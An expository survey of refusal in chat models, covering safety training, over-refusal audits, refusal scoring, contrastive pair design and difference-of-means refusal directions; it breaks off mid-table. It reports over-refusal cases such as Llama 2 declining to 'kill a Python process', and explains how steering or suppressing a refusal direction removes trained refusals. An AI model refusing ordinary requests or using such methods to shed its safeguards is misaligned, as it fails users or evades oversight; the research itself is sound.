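# Using paired responses to find and control refusal in language models

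## How chat models come to refuse, and what can be read inside them

A refusal is a reply in which a chat model declines to do what the user asked. Developers train models to refuse requests that could cause harm, and researchers study and adjust refusal with contrastive pairs, which are two texts meant to differ in one attribute and match in everything else. Some pairs hold two answers to the same request, one refusing and one complying. Others hold two requests, one harmful and one harmless, that lead the model to behave differently. Researchers train models on these pairs and also compare the numbers a model computes for each side, looking for a "refusal direction", a pattern that makes the model refuse when researchers add it and refuse less when they suppress it.

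### From text predictor to chat model

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Its developer runs it over a very large body of writing and adjusts its parameters (also called weights, often many billions of numbers) to make each actual next word a little more probable. After this pretraining, the model can continue almost any passage. It does not reliably answer questions, because a question in ordinary writing may just as well be followed by another question, and it has no particular tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

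Further training, or post-training, makes an assistant out of the predictor. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the safety part of this process at OpenAI, which has two stages. In the supervised stage the model learns to imitate example replies. To produce the examples, the team places the relevant safety policy in front of a request, has a reasoning model work out an answer with the policy in view, and uses a judge model to throw out unsafe answers. The team then deletes the policy from the request and trains on what is left, so that the model learns to follow the policy without having it in front of it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. (Preference optimisation, a related method, trains on pairs of better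 and worse answers.)

Classic refusal training scored a model on whether it correctly complied or refused, and that choice depended on the apparent intent of the request. Yuan and colleagues show that this approach is brittle by comparing two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. One reads like an engineering exercise, while the other opens with a blunt demand to be told how. OpenAI's o3 model answered the first in full and refused the second.

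For GPT-5 the company changed the reward to

$$r = h \times s,$$

where *s*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reply keeps to the safety policy and *h*, also between 0 and 1, measures how helpful it is. A clear violation earns nothing however useful it may be. A curt refusal is safe but earns little, while a refusal that explains itself and offers a workable alternative can earn a good deal. In a controlled comparison, where only the style of safety training differed, the model with the new reward was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and about as safe on openly malicious ones. One side effect bears on contrastive pairs: a model trained this way often declines part of a request and helps with the rest, so "refusing answer" and "complying answer" are less tidy categories than they were in 2023.

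### Two kinds of error

A safety-trained model can err by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. The second error is over-refusal, which *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines as denying a query that sounds harmful but is benign. One well-known test question is how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, replied that it could not advise on harming any living being, "including a Python process".

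It would be natural to suppose that the two errors trade off, so that a more cautious model makes more of one and fewer of the other. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates in 21 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Across the models the rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). Four results on OR-Bench, a set of borderline requests, show how far models can differ:

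| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests met with unsafe content |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen does well on both counts and Airavata does badly on both, so a high refusal rate is not evidence of safety. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that over-refusing models react to risky-sounding surface features rather than to what the user wants. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused to engage with a user who had written only that they were proud to be Jewish. However, the correlation is across models with different training, so it doesn't show what happens when someone increases a single model's tendency to refuse. In that case, the two errors may well trade off.

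Most of the audited models are a year or more behind the current ones, and over-refusal has since fallen in the leading companies' models. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model refused none of the company's harmless test requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a host puts before a conversation). OpenAI reported in the same month that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor both at answering harmless requests and at refusing harmful ones. Measured refusal rates depend heavily on the test, though. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran public test sets on six commercial models in August 2026. No model refused more than 2.8% of XSTest, an older collection of harmless requests, but the models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of FalseReject, a newer collection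 designed to be harder.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it looks up a starting vector, a list of numbers that in current models is thousands of entries long. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

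$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for the token at position *i* as it enters layer *l*. The attention step (Attn) gathers information from that position and all earlier ones. The MLP, a small neural network, uses only the vector at that position. Each step takes the vector as input and adds its output to it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It selects one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

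An activation is the list of numbers at one position and one layer. A 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 1,600 activations before the model begins its reply, so researchers have to choose which positions and layers to examine.

Many studies of refusal measure a chat model's activations just after the user's request. Software wraps each request in a template of fixed markers, including one that closes the user's turn and one that opens the assistant's. The model's attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the markers after the request are the first positions after the full request is available to the model. These markers are also the same tokens whatever the user typed. If the activations at one of them differ between two prompts, the difference comes from the earlier text and from what the model has computed about it. Arditi and colleagues took their measurements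 at these positions.

Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, found that deleting the template tokens after a request made chat models refuse harmful requests much less often. This suggests that a refusal sometimes forms at those positions. They also found that activations at the last token of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the last token of the template clustered by whether the model went on to refuse.

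### Attributes as directions

Comparing activations is useful only if they have a structure that people can describe. Researchers usually assume that a network represents an attribute of its input as a direction in the space of activations, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Word vectors provided an early example. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction stood for gender. Researchers look for a refusal direction in a similar way, by averaging the activations on each side of many pairs and subtracting one average from the other.

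Three operations recur in this work, and a two-dimensional example can show them. The direction (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by this length gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). The example activation is (2, 1).

- The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.
- Because (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, this number is also the size of the activation's projection: how far the activation reaches along the direction. A negative value would mean that it points the other way.
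- The cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which leaves only the angle: 2 / (√5 × 1) ≈ 0.89. It runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction).

Doubling the activation to (4, 2) doubles the projection to 4 and leaves the cosine at 0.89. For the activation (4, −3), both are zero. Under the hypothesis, the projection is the measure that matters. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) describes a steady relation in which the presence of the property rises or falls with the projection. The cosine is mainly useful for comparing two directions, such as refusal directions from two sets of pairs. In thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a cosine near zero is weak evidence that two directions represent neatly separate concepts.

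*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all attributes are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version is false, because language models represent the days of the week as a circle, for instance, and numbers as a spiral when they add. The weak version has a great deal of support, including for refusal in two open-weight models, but evidence that one attribute is a direction doesn't show that another is.

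The definition of an attribute can determine how accurately it can be read from a model. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers looked inside a model trained on Othello games for a direction separating black stones from white, and their readings were right only 62–75% of the time. When they looked for "my stone" against "your stone", accuracy reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction is well defined only for a stated model, layer, attribute and set of test data, a limit that also applies to claims about "the refusal direction".

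### Scoring refusals

Experiments on refusal involve thousands of replies, too many to read, so researchers count refusals automatically. The older method searches for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". This takes almost no compute and gives the same answer every time. It suited the models of its day, which refused in set wording. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a 2026 taxonomy of refusals, reports that 72% of GPT-4o's 144 unexplained refusals were identical.

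Newer models vary their wording and give reasons when they refuse, and phrase matching now overcounts refusals for some models and undercounts them for others. On the 7,664 prompts in Jordan's test, phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while two judge models agreed on 20.9%. The phrase-matching rate was higher because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which declines in a conversational tone, phrase matching gave 7.0%, compared with 11.5% from the judges.

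Searching for refusal phrases misclassifies some replies. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, describe partial compliance, a cooperative-sounding answer that stays general and leaves out anything a user could act on. Such an answer contains no refusal phrase. Gibberish doesn't either, so if altering a model's activations breaks the model, its replies are still scored as compliant. Arditi and colleagues therefore added a second score, for which a separate model, Llama Guard 2, classified each reply as safe or unsafe.

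Most recent work gives the first task to a model as well. The judge reads the request and the reply and assigns a label, and the result depends on which labels it can choose from. Al Hasan and Biswas used three: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-point scale that runs from a direct answer to a reply that scolds the user or ends the conversation. Judges agree well on what a refusal is, but less on what counts as harmful compliance. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, two judges from different model families gave over-refusal rates that correlated at 0.990 and harmful compliance rates that correlated at 0.356. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%, largely because they differed on replies with disclaimers or indirect help.

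A judge may also err mostly in one direction. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, a 2026 study of refusal in several model designs, checked its main judge against human raters on 97 replies. They agreed on 94.8%, and in all five disagreements the judge counted a reply as compliance when the raters considered it safe. Findings about how often a model refuses are therefore more reliable than findings about how much harm it does once it stops refusing, and figures from different judges are hard to compare.

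### Open weights and hosted models

Someone who downloads a model's weights can record the activation at any layer and position, and can alter those activations while the model runs (steering). They can also change the template, train the model further, or permanently disable its refusals. A user of a hosted model sends text and gets text back, but cannot see the activations and often cannot tell what produced a refusal.

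Jordan distinguishes three places where a hosted service can stop a request: a classifier that screens incoming requests, the model's own reply, and a filter on outgoing replies. On the 7,664 test prompts, the incoming classifier stopped 794 requests to Opus 5, including 517 that the test sets label harmless. The model wrote 790 refusals, so about half of the apparent refusals came from the classifier. A host can adjust the classifier without changing the model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms.

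The system prompt also affects refusal. In Anthropic's September figures, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests without a system prompt and to 99.53% on claude.ai, the company's consumer service. Over-refusal rose from zero without a system prompt to 0.34% on claude.ai.

A downloaded model comes with none of these outer layers. Anyone running an open-weight model can add a classifier or leave it out, and without one, the refusals trained into the weights are the only safeguard. Experiments on refusal directions study these trained refusals, and outside researchers can run them only on open-weight models. Companies hold the weights of their own models and can do the same work privately. OpenAI, for example, added classifiers to GPT-5.6's safeguards to detect cyber abuse from the model's activations.

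## What makes two texts a good contrastive pair

Before researchers used contrastive pairs to look inside chat models, they used them to train classifiers. A classifier trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative may learn that "horror" is more common in bad reviews and "romantic" in good ones, and then classify reviews partly by genre. Counterfactual augmentation addresses this by having an editor rewrite each training text just enough to reverse its label, then training the classifier on both versions. If the editor changes only the words that express the reviewer's opinion, "horror" appears equally often with both labels and no longer helps predict them.

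Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tested the idea on 2,440 IMDb film reviews. They paid online workers to reverse each review's verdict while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. In a review of a sports film, one worker changed the "worst" scene to the "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. Each revision took about five minutes. The table gives the accuracy of two classifiers: a support vector machine (SVM), which weighs individual words, and BERT, a pretrained language model from Google.

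| Training reviews | SVM, original reviews | SVM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400, half of them edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

When trained only on original reviews, the SVM did no better than chance on the edited ones. Training on both kinds fixed this and lowered accuracy on the originals by less than two points. BERT improved less because it already classified edited reviews fairly well. The mixed data also improved accuracy on text from other sources. On Amazon product reviews, BERT reached 85.1% with the mixed set and 80.0% with the same number of original reviews.

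The second task was natural language inference, in which a program reads a premise and decides whether a hypothesis follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Workers edited one sentence and left the other alone, which produced 6,664 new training examples from about 1,670 originals. When these were added to BERT's training data, its accuracy on examples with edited premises rose from 44.6% to 64.6%, while its accuracy on unedited examples fell from 77.8% to 73.5%.

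Other researchers made such edits by rule. Kaushik and colleagues describe how Lu and colleagues (2018) automatically swapped gendered words to balance the data from which a model learns what words mean. For example, they paired a sentence about a doctor who ran because "he" was late with a copy that used "she". The swap is harder in Spanish or Hebrew because other words have to agree with the noun, so Zmigrod and colleagues (2019) had to build a separate model to work out which other words must change.

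### Pairs as tests

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, two words such as "pat" and "bat" that differ in one sound and in meaning. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, extended the idea from pairs to small groups of test examples. To build a contrast set, an expert makes small changes to an existing test example, usually ones that change the right answer. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every version right, including the original.

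"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" presents contrast sets for ten datasets. A BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original film reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones. People scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the edits had not simply made the task harder. Results were worse for grammar. In "We ate spaghetti with forks" the last two words belong with the eating, and in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" they belong with the spaghetti. A parser that scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark was consistent on only 17.3% of the sets built around this ambiguity. It preferred one attachment and almost never switched when the final phrase changed.

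If a model fails on a contrast set, its rule is wrong near the original example. Passing is weaker evidence that the rule is right, because experts can't write every possible edit of that example.

### When edited data fails to help

The benefits for training were less dependable. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on all 8,300 inference examples from Kaushik's team, originals and edits together. They trained other copies on the 1,700 originals alone and on 8,300 ordinary examples. On inference examples from other kinds of text, the models trained with the edits did better than those trained on the originals alone, but no better than those trained on ordinary examples. On test sentences with an irrelevant negation added, they did worse than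 both. Edited examples also repeat most of the wording of their originals, and the set that included them had only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. Suppose a premise describes two children eating pizza, and the hypothesis is that two children are eating something. An editor makes the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears with both labels, just as "horror" did, so the classifier learns to ignore it. But "two" is relevant, because changing it to "three" would also have made the hypothesis false. Editing therefore removes shortcuts, but it also teaches the classifier to ignore relevant words that the editor happened to leave alone.

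Joshi and He prove a version of this for a linear classifier. The label *y* is 1 or −1. Each example has relevant features that the editor changes, with average value $y\mu_1$, relevant features that the editor leaves alone, with average $y\mu_2$, and spurious features. A good edit moves the first group to its typical value for the opposite label. The second group keeps its value while the label flips, so across originals and edits its average association with the label is

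$$\tfrac{1}{2}(y\mu_2)(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}(y\mu_2)(-y) = 0.$$

The classifier therefore gives no weight to these features or to the spurious ones. In the simple case where every feature has unit variance and the relevant and spurious features are equally strong ($\lVert\mu_1\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu_2\rVert^2 = 1$), adding edited data increases test error whenever the edits cover less than about three quarters of the relevant signal ($\lVert\mu_1\rVert^2 < (1+\sqrt{13})/6 \approx 0.767$).

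Real data showed a similar pattern. After training on inference examples that editors had changed only by inserting words, RoBERTa scored 79.3% on new insertions but 55.0% on edits involving negation. It scored 69.3% on the same negation edits after training on ordinary data. When Joshi and He increased the number of edit types but kept the total at 1,400 examples, accuracy on other kinds of text rose. Edited data beat ordinary data only in sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples.

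These objections are based on inference and question answering tasks, where changing almost any word can change the answer. The film reviews are a more favourable case, probably because a review repeats its verdict many times and an editor has to change most of those statements. Even for reviews, very small edits may not be best. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated rewrites that kept only some resemblance to the original review, and in some settings training on these produced better sentiment classifiers than training on the human edits.

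More recently, language models have done much of the editing. *SALAD* (2025) uses a simple prompt to ask a model for small edits and argues that these still add varied sentence patterns. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) found that model-written counterfactuals generally made classifiers more robust across languages on SIB200, a multilingual topic dataset. Most of this work still trains fairly small models, as *COFFEQA* (2026) notes in its review of the field, so there is little evidence on whether Joshi and He's objection holds for today's large models.

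### Prompt pairs

When researchers average activations over many pairs and subtract, whatever the two sides share also cancels, leaving any regular differences, including unintended ones.

A prompt pair holds the model and its chat template fixed and changes the request. In many refusal studies, the two requests have little else in common, differing in topic and vocabulary as well as harm. The sample prompts in *COSMIC* (2025), drawn from widely used collections, include harmful requests for fake news and phishing sites and a harmless request for three animals with hollow bones. A larger sample doesn't remove these differences, because they are present throughout the collection.

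*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) matches requests much more closely. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violent verbs with harmless targets, and violence in video games. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts, made with small edits that keep the alarming word but change the meaning, so "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". There are fewer unsafe prompts because some serve as the contrast for two safe ones.

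Röttger and colleagues built the collection to measure over-refusal, and they found a lot of it in 2023. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that put violent or criminal words in a safe context, such as a video game. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters. The researchers attribute the problem to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. Current commercial models refuse very few of these prompts.

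XSTest also shows a limit of prompt pairs. If a model refuses both the Python question and its violent counterpart, the two prompts differ in harm but not in refusal. If it refuses only the violent one, as it should, harm and refusal change together, and the pair alone can't show which of them a difference in activations reflects. Harm and refusal therefore become harder to separate with such pairs as the model gets better at judging what to refuse.

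Recent studies try to control the remaining differences. *The Safety Operator* (2026) adds 200 model-written pairs to 100 from an existing benchmark, and both requests in a pair share their main topic nouns. Its harmless requests avoid openly protective wording, such as asking about security measures that prevent an attack, because models immediately recognise it as safe. Models refused 18–20% of the more ambiguously worded harmless requests, about the same rate as on the existing benchmark. Matching the topic can introduce a new difference, though. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), both requests concern the same topic, but the harmless one asks for facts or history and the harmful one asks for things like propaganda or demeaning content, so the pairs differ in the kind of writing as well as in harm.

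*ALTSTEER* (2026) instead uses only harmful prompts, drawn from a sample of 2,500 examples, and compares those that a model refused with those it answered. This removes the large difference between harmful and harmless requests, but no prompt has a matched partner, and the refused prompts may well be more blatant or more severe. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) matches its prompts more closely. The two prompts in each pair differ in the reason for refusing (lack of knowledge or danger), and the instructions for writing them forbid any extra urgency or detail on the dangerous side. Every refused prompt also has a control with nearly the same wording but without the trigger.

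### Response pairs and repeated samples

The two texts in a response pair are different answers to the same request, so the topic and harmfulness of the request are the same for both. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes one way to make such pairs. The researchers instruct a model to write five refusals and five affirmative answers to each query. A judge model checks the responses, and the researchers keep 200 pairs in which both responses follow their instructions. The responses are fluent, but an instructed refusal may differ from a spontaneous one.

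*C-ΔΘ* (2026) instead joins each of 100 harmless instructions to each of 100 refusal templates and, separately, to each of 100 compliance templates, which gives 10,000 texts on each side. Every instruction appears equally often with refusal and compliance, so the instructions are balanced, but the wording of the templates is not. Any phrasing that the refusal templates share therefore enters the average. Contrastive activation addition, a method that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines, avoids most of this problem by reducing the reply to the one token that selects an answer to a multiple-choice question.

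A third source of pairs is the model's inconsistency. A chat model may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next because it picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that 12–24% of test prompts, depending on the model, drew both refusals and answers at a temperature of 1. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, the figure was still 5–12%, because of small numerical differences in the hardware and errors by the judge model.

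Repeated samples keep the whole prompt fixed, and the model writes both replies without being told to refuse or comply. However, only borderline prompts produce both outcomes, so we can learn little from these pairs about requests that a model always refuses. They are also useless at the template markers after the request, because the model has read the same text in both runs and its activations there are the same apart from rounding errors. The runs diverge only when the model samples a different token, and from then on every comparison also reflects differences in the replies' wording.

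### A refusal and a full answer

Suppose someone asks how to open a locked car. One reply apologizes in a single sentence, and the other explains the steps over several paragraphs. Both respond to the same question and only one refuses, but they also differ in length, tone, opening words and information, so they are less well matched than they seem.

The first words of a reply usually show whether it is a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that, in replies to questions about hazardous knowledge, "I" opened the large majority of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and almost none of its compliant answers, which most often began with "The" or "To". *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses lists of typical words, such as "Sorry" and "cannot" against "Sure" and "Here", to measure how strongly a model leans towards refusing. If researchers take activations at the first word of each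 reply, the average difference between refusals and compliant answers may represent little more than the difference between "I" and "The". A simple check would be to include compliant answers that begin with "I can explain".

Length differs just as regularly. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) warn in *AutoLexSteer* that the two sides of a contrast often differ in length, syntax, format and framing, and that a direction may encode these instead of the intended concept. Their pairs are lists of clues for related words such as "bank" and "treasury". They drop any pair whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens, a check that a one-line refusal paired with a full answer would fail. They also drop pairs that reveal the word or fail other checks, which leaves about 130 of 500 candidates.

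Some of these differences are easy to reduce. Zheng and colleagues had a model write five replies to each query, including two refusals that gave a reason or pointed the user elsewhere. Such refusals can be as long as a short answer. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of AI tools for creative writers, produced refusals in five tones, including humorous, romantic and critical ones, so it is possible to change the tone of a reply and still refuse. Controlling tone matters because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different refusal directions produce different styles of refusal.

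The hardest difference to remove from a pair is the information each response gives, because the point of refusing is normally to withhold it. But a response can withhold information without declining, as in partial compliance, or decline without withholding it. When asked about ways of killing time at an airport, Llama 2 declined to suggest anything harmful or illegal and then listed pleasant ways to pass the time. An ordinary pair compares a response that declines and withholds information with one that accepts and provides it. Adding the two mixed cases would show which part of the difference in activations goes with declining and which with the missing information.

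Researchers can also leave out the reply. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), which deals with honesty, uses pairs that share a question and context, differ in a phrase describing the model's persona, and stop before any answer begins. The length and tone of a reply then cannot affect the comparison, though the wording of the persona phrase still can. The researcher also has to assume that the phrase changes the model's internal state as intended.

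### Whether one attribute can vary alone

For some attributes, a pair of texts can come close to meeting the strict definition. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", which differ in one word. A full answer and a refusal have to differ by more than that, because changing a single word doesn't turn one into the other.

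*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) gives a more careful definition, in which an ideal counterfactual changes one attribute, lets that change have its natural effects on other features, and keeps all independent factors constant. By this standard, a refusal may be shorter than an answer, since its shortness is partly a result of refusing, but it should not differ in topic, because refusing doesn't cause that difference. The paper calls these counterfactuals intractable for text and uses approximations written by a language model. Even pairs that met the definition might not give a direction that isolates refusal. A difference in length caused by refusing still enters the average, so adding the resulting direction to a model may shorten its replies as well as make it refuse.

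The approximations have measurable flaws. *RATE* (2024) studies reward models by having a language model rewrite a text to change one attribute, such as its sentiment. A second rewrite that reverses the change doesn't restore the original scores, so the rewriting must also have altered things like grammar or tone. Human edits can be detected too. In Kaushik's data, BERT could tell edited film reviews from the originals 77.3% of the time. There is also no single smallest edit. When two workers revised the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by less in longer reviews.

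Requiring the two texts to differ in only one attribute can also make a pair unrealistic. Attributes are correlated in ordinary text, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) notes that changing one feature at a time can produce combinations that don't occur in real data. For example, a refusal padded to the length of a six-paragraph answer would match the answer in length but would be unlike what a model normally writes.

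The more practical standard is balance across the whole collection. Kaushik's editors left traces, but they turned positive reviews negative as often as the reverse, so the traces were equally common under both labels and could not predict sentiment. The same approach works for refusal if both refusals and compliant replies include long, short, warm and curt examples, and if the collection includes harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Researchers can balance only the differences they think to list, which is one reason to test a direction on requests and replies that differ from the pairs used to find it.

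## From pairs to a direction: the difference of means

The usual way to turn contrastive pairs into a direction is to subtract the average activation on one side from the average on the other, which is called the difference of means. This needs no training and takes minutes. But it always produces a direction, even if the pairs are badly matched or the model has no internal feature that corresponds to the attribute. Much of the research since 2023 has therefore been about telling useful directions from accidental ones.

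### The calculation

For refusal and response pairs, the procedure has four steps.

1. Choose one layer and one token position, and use the same ones for every text.
2. Run the model on each request followed by its refusing answer, and record the activation.
3. Do the same with each complying answer.
4. Average the activations from the refusing answers, average those from the complying answers, and subtract the second average from the first.

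With *N* pairs, and with $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ for the two activations from pair *i*, the direction is

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i^+ - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i^-.$$

The left-hand form averages the differences within pairs, and the right-hand form subtracts one overall average from the other. They are equal because the terms of a sum can be rearranged. Wang and colleagues compute the left-hand form so they can inspect each pair's difference before averaging.

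Because of this equality, the pairing itself doesn't affect the result. Shuffling the complying answers, so that a refusal about cooking is paired with an answer about chemistry, would give the same direction. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) notes that the method needs only a set of positive examples and a set of negative ones, which may differ in size. Pairing still helps because it balances the two sets. If every refusal about cooking has a partner about cooking, the topic contributes equally to both averages.

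### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations had only three entries, which stood for refusal, topic and length. Two requests, each with a refusing and a complying answer, might give these values:

| Request | Answer | Refusal | Topic | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Refusing | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | Complying | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chemistry | Refusing | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Chemistry | Complying | 1 | 5 | 3 |

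The cooking pair gives (3, 1, 0) − (1, 1, 2) = (2, 0, −2), and the chemistry pair gives (3, 5, 1) − (1, 5, 3) = (2, 0, −2), so their average is also (2, 0, −2). Topic cancels because the two responses in each pair share it. The refusals are shorter in both pairs, however, so the direction mixes refusal with brevity.

Suppose the collection contained only a refusal about chemistry and an answer about cooking. The difference would be (3, 5, 1) − (1, 1, 2) = (2, 4, −1), which reflects chemistry more than refusal. The opposite mismatch, a refusal about cooking and an answer about chemistry, gives (2, −4, −3). The average of the two differences is again (2, 0, −2), as the equation implies.

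The length entry can be fixed the same way. A long refusal at (3, 1, 2) and a curt answer at (1, 1, 0) differ by (2, 0, 2), and averaging this with the original cooking pair leaves (2, 0, 0). More pairs of the original kind would reduce only the random error from differences between texts. That error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, so 400 pairs leave about a twentieth of the random error of one pair. In a real model nobody can read off the −2, because the activation has thousands of unlabeled entries.

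### From single pairs to representation engineering

Early work used very few examples. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on both words, padded to the same number of tokens, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer. They then multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it to the model's activations on a new prompt. The unsteered model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model continued it with a declaration of love.

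They also built a vector for the topic of weddings and tested it on GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. When they added the vector at the best layer, over 90% of the completions contained words related to weddings, compared with about 2% without it. However, a topic is easy to steer toward, and a direction from a single pair includes every other difference between the two prompts.

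In *Representation Engineering*, published later in 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed a broader programme for reading and controlling what a model represents. To study a concept such as truthfulness, they put statements into a template that asked the model how much of the concept each contained, and recorded the activation at the last token. They took differences between pairs of activations and found their first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. They scored a new text for the concept by taking the dot product of its activation with this direction. Between 5 and 128 examples were typically enough. The component can be computed without labels, but a few labelled examples are needed to choose a layer and decide which end of the direction means "true".

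On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the Llama 2 chat models averaged 32% accuracy when scored by the answer to which they assigned the highest probability. Reading the answer from the truthfulness direction raised this to between 57% and 61%, depending on which of three sets of examples the researchers used to find the direction. They also reported that pairing improved the results when the two members of a pair differed only in the target concept.

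### Contrastive activation addition

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) combined Turner's addition with hundreds of closely matched pairs. The two texts in each pair match in topic, length and wording because they contain the same multiple-choice question and the same two answer options. They differ only in the letter at the end. One question in the refusal set is about how to plagiarise an essay without detection. Option A offers a tip, and option B declines and recommends original work, so the text ending in "A" is the complying side and the text ending in "B" is the refusing side.

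The letter still differs within each pair, but if each letter marks the refusing option half the time, averaging cancels the difference between "A" and "B". The remaining difference should reflect the meaning of the chosen option. To check that a letter was enough to evoke a behaviour, the researchers let the model continue after it, and the model typically justified that choice.

The researchers studied seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat: refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction), survival instinct, a preference for immediate rewards, and a willingness to coordinate with other AIs. Each behaviour had between 290 and 1,000 pairs. Refusal had 408, written by GPT-4. When the researchers plotted the 7-billion-parameter model's refusal activations in two dimensions, the refusing and complying sides were mixed at layer 9 but clearly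 separate at layer 10, about a third of the way through the model. The other behaviours also separated abruptly.

For the main test, they added the difference of means to the activations at every position after the user's prompt, multiplied by −1, 0 or +1. They then measured the average probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, on 50 questions that they had not used to build the vector. The 13-billion-parameter model gave these results:

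| Behaviour | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
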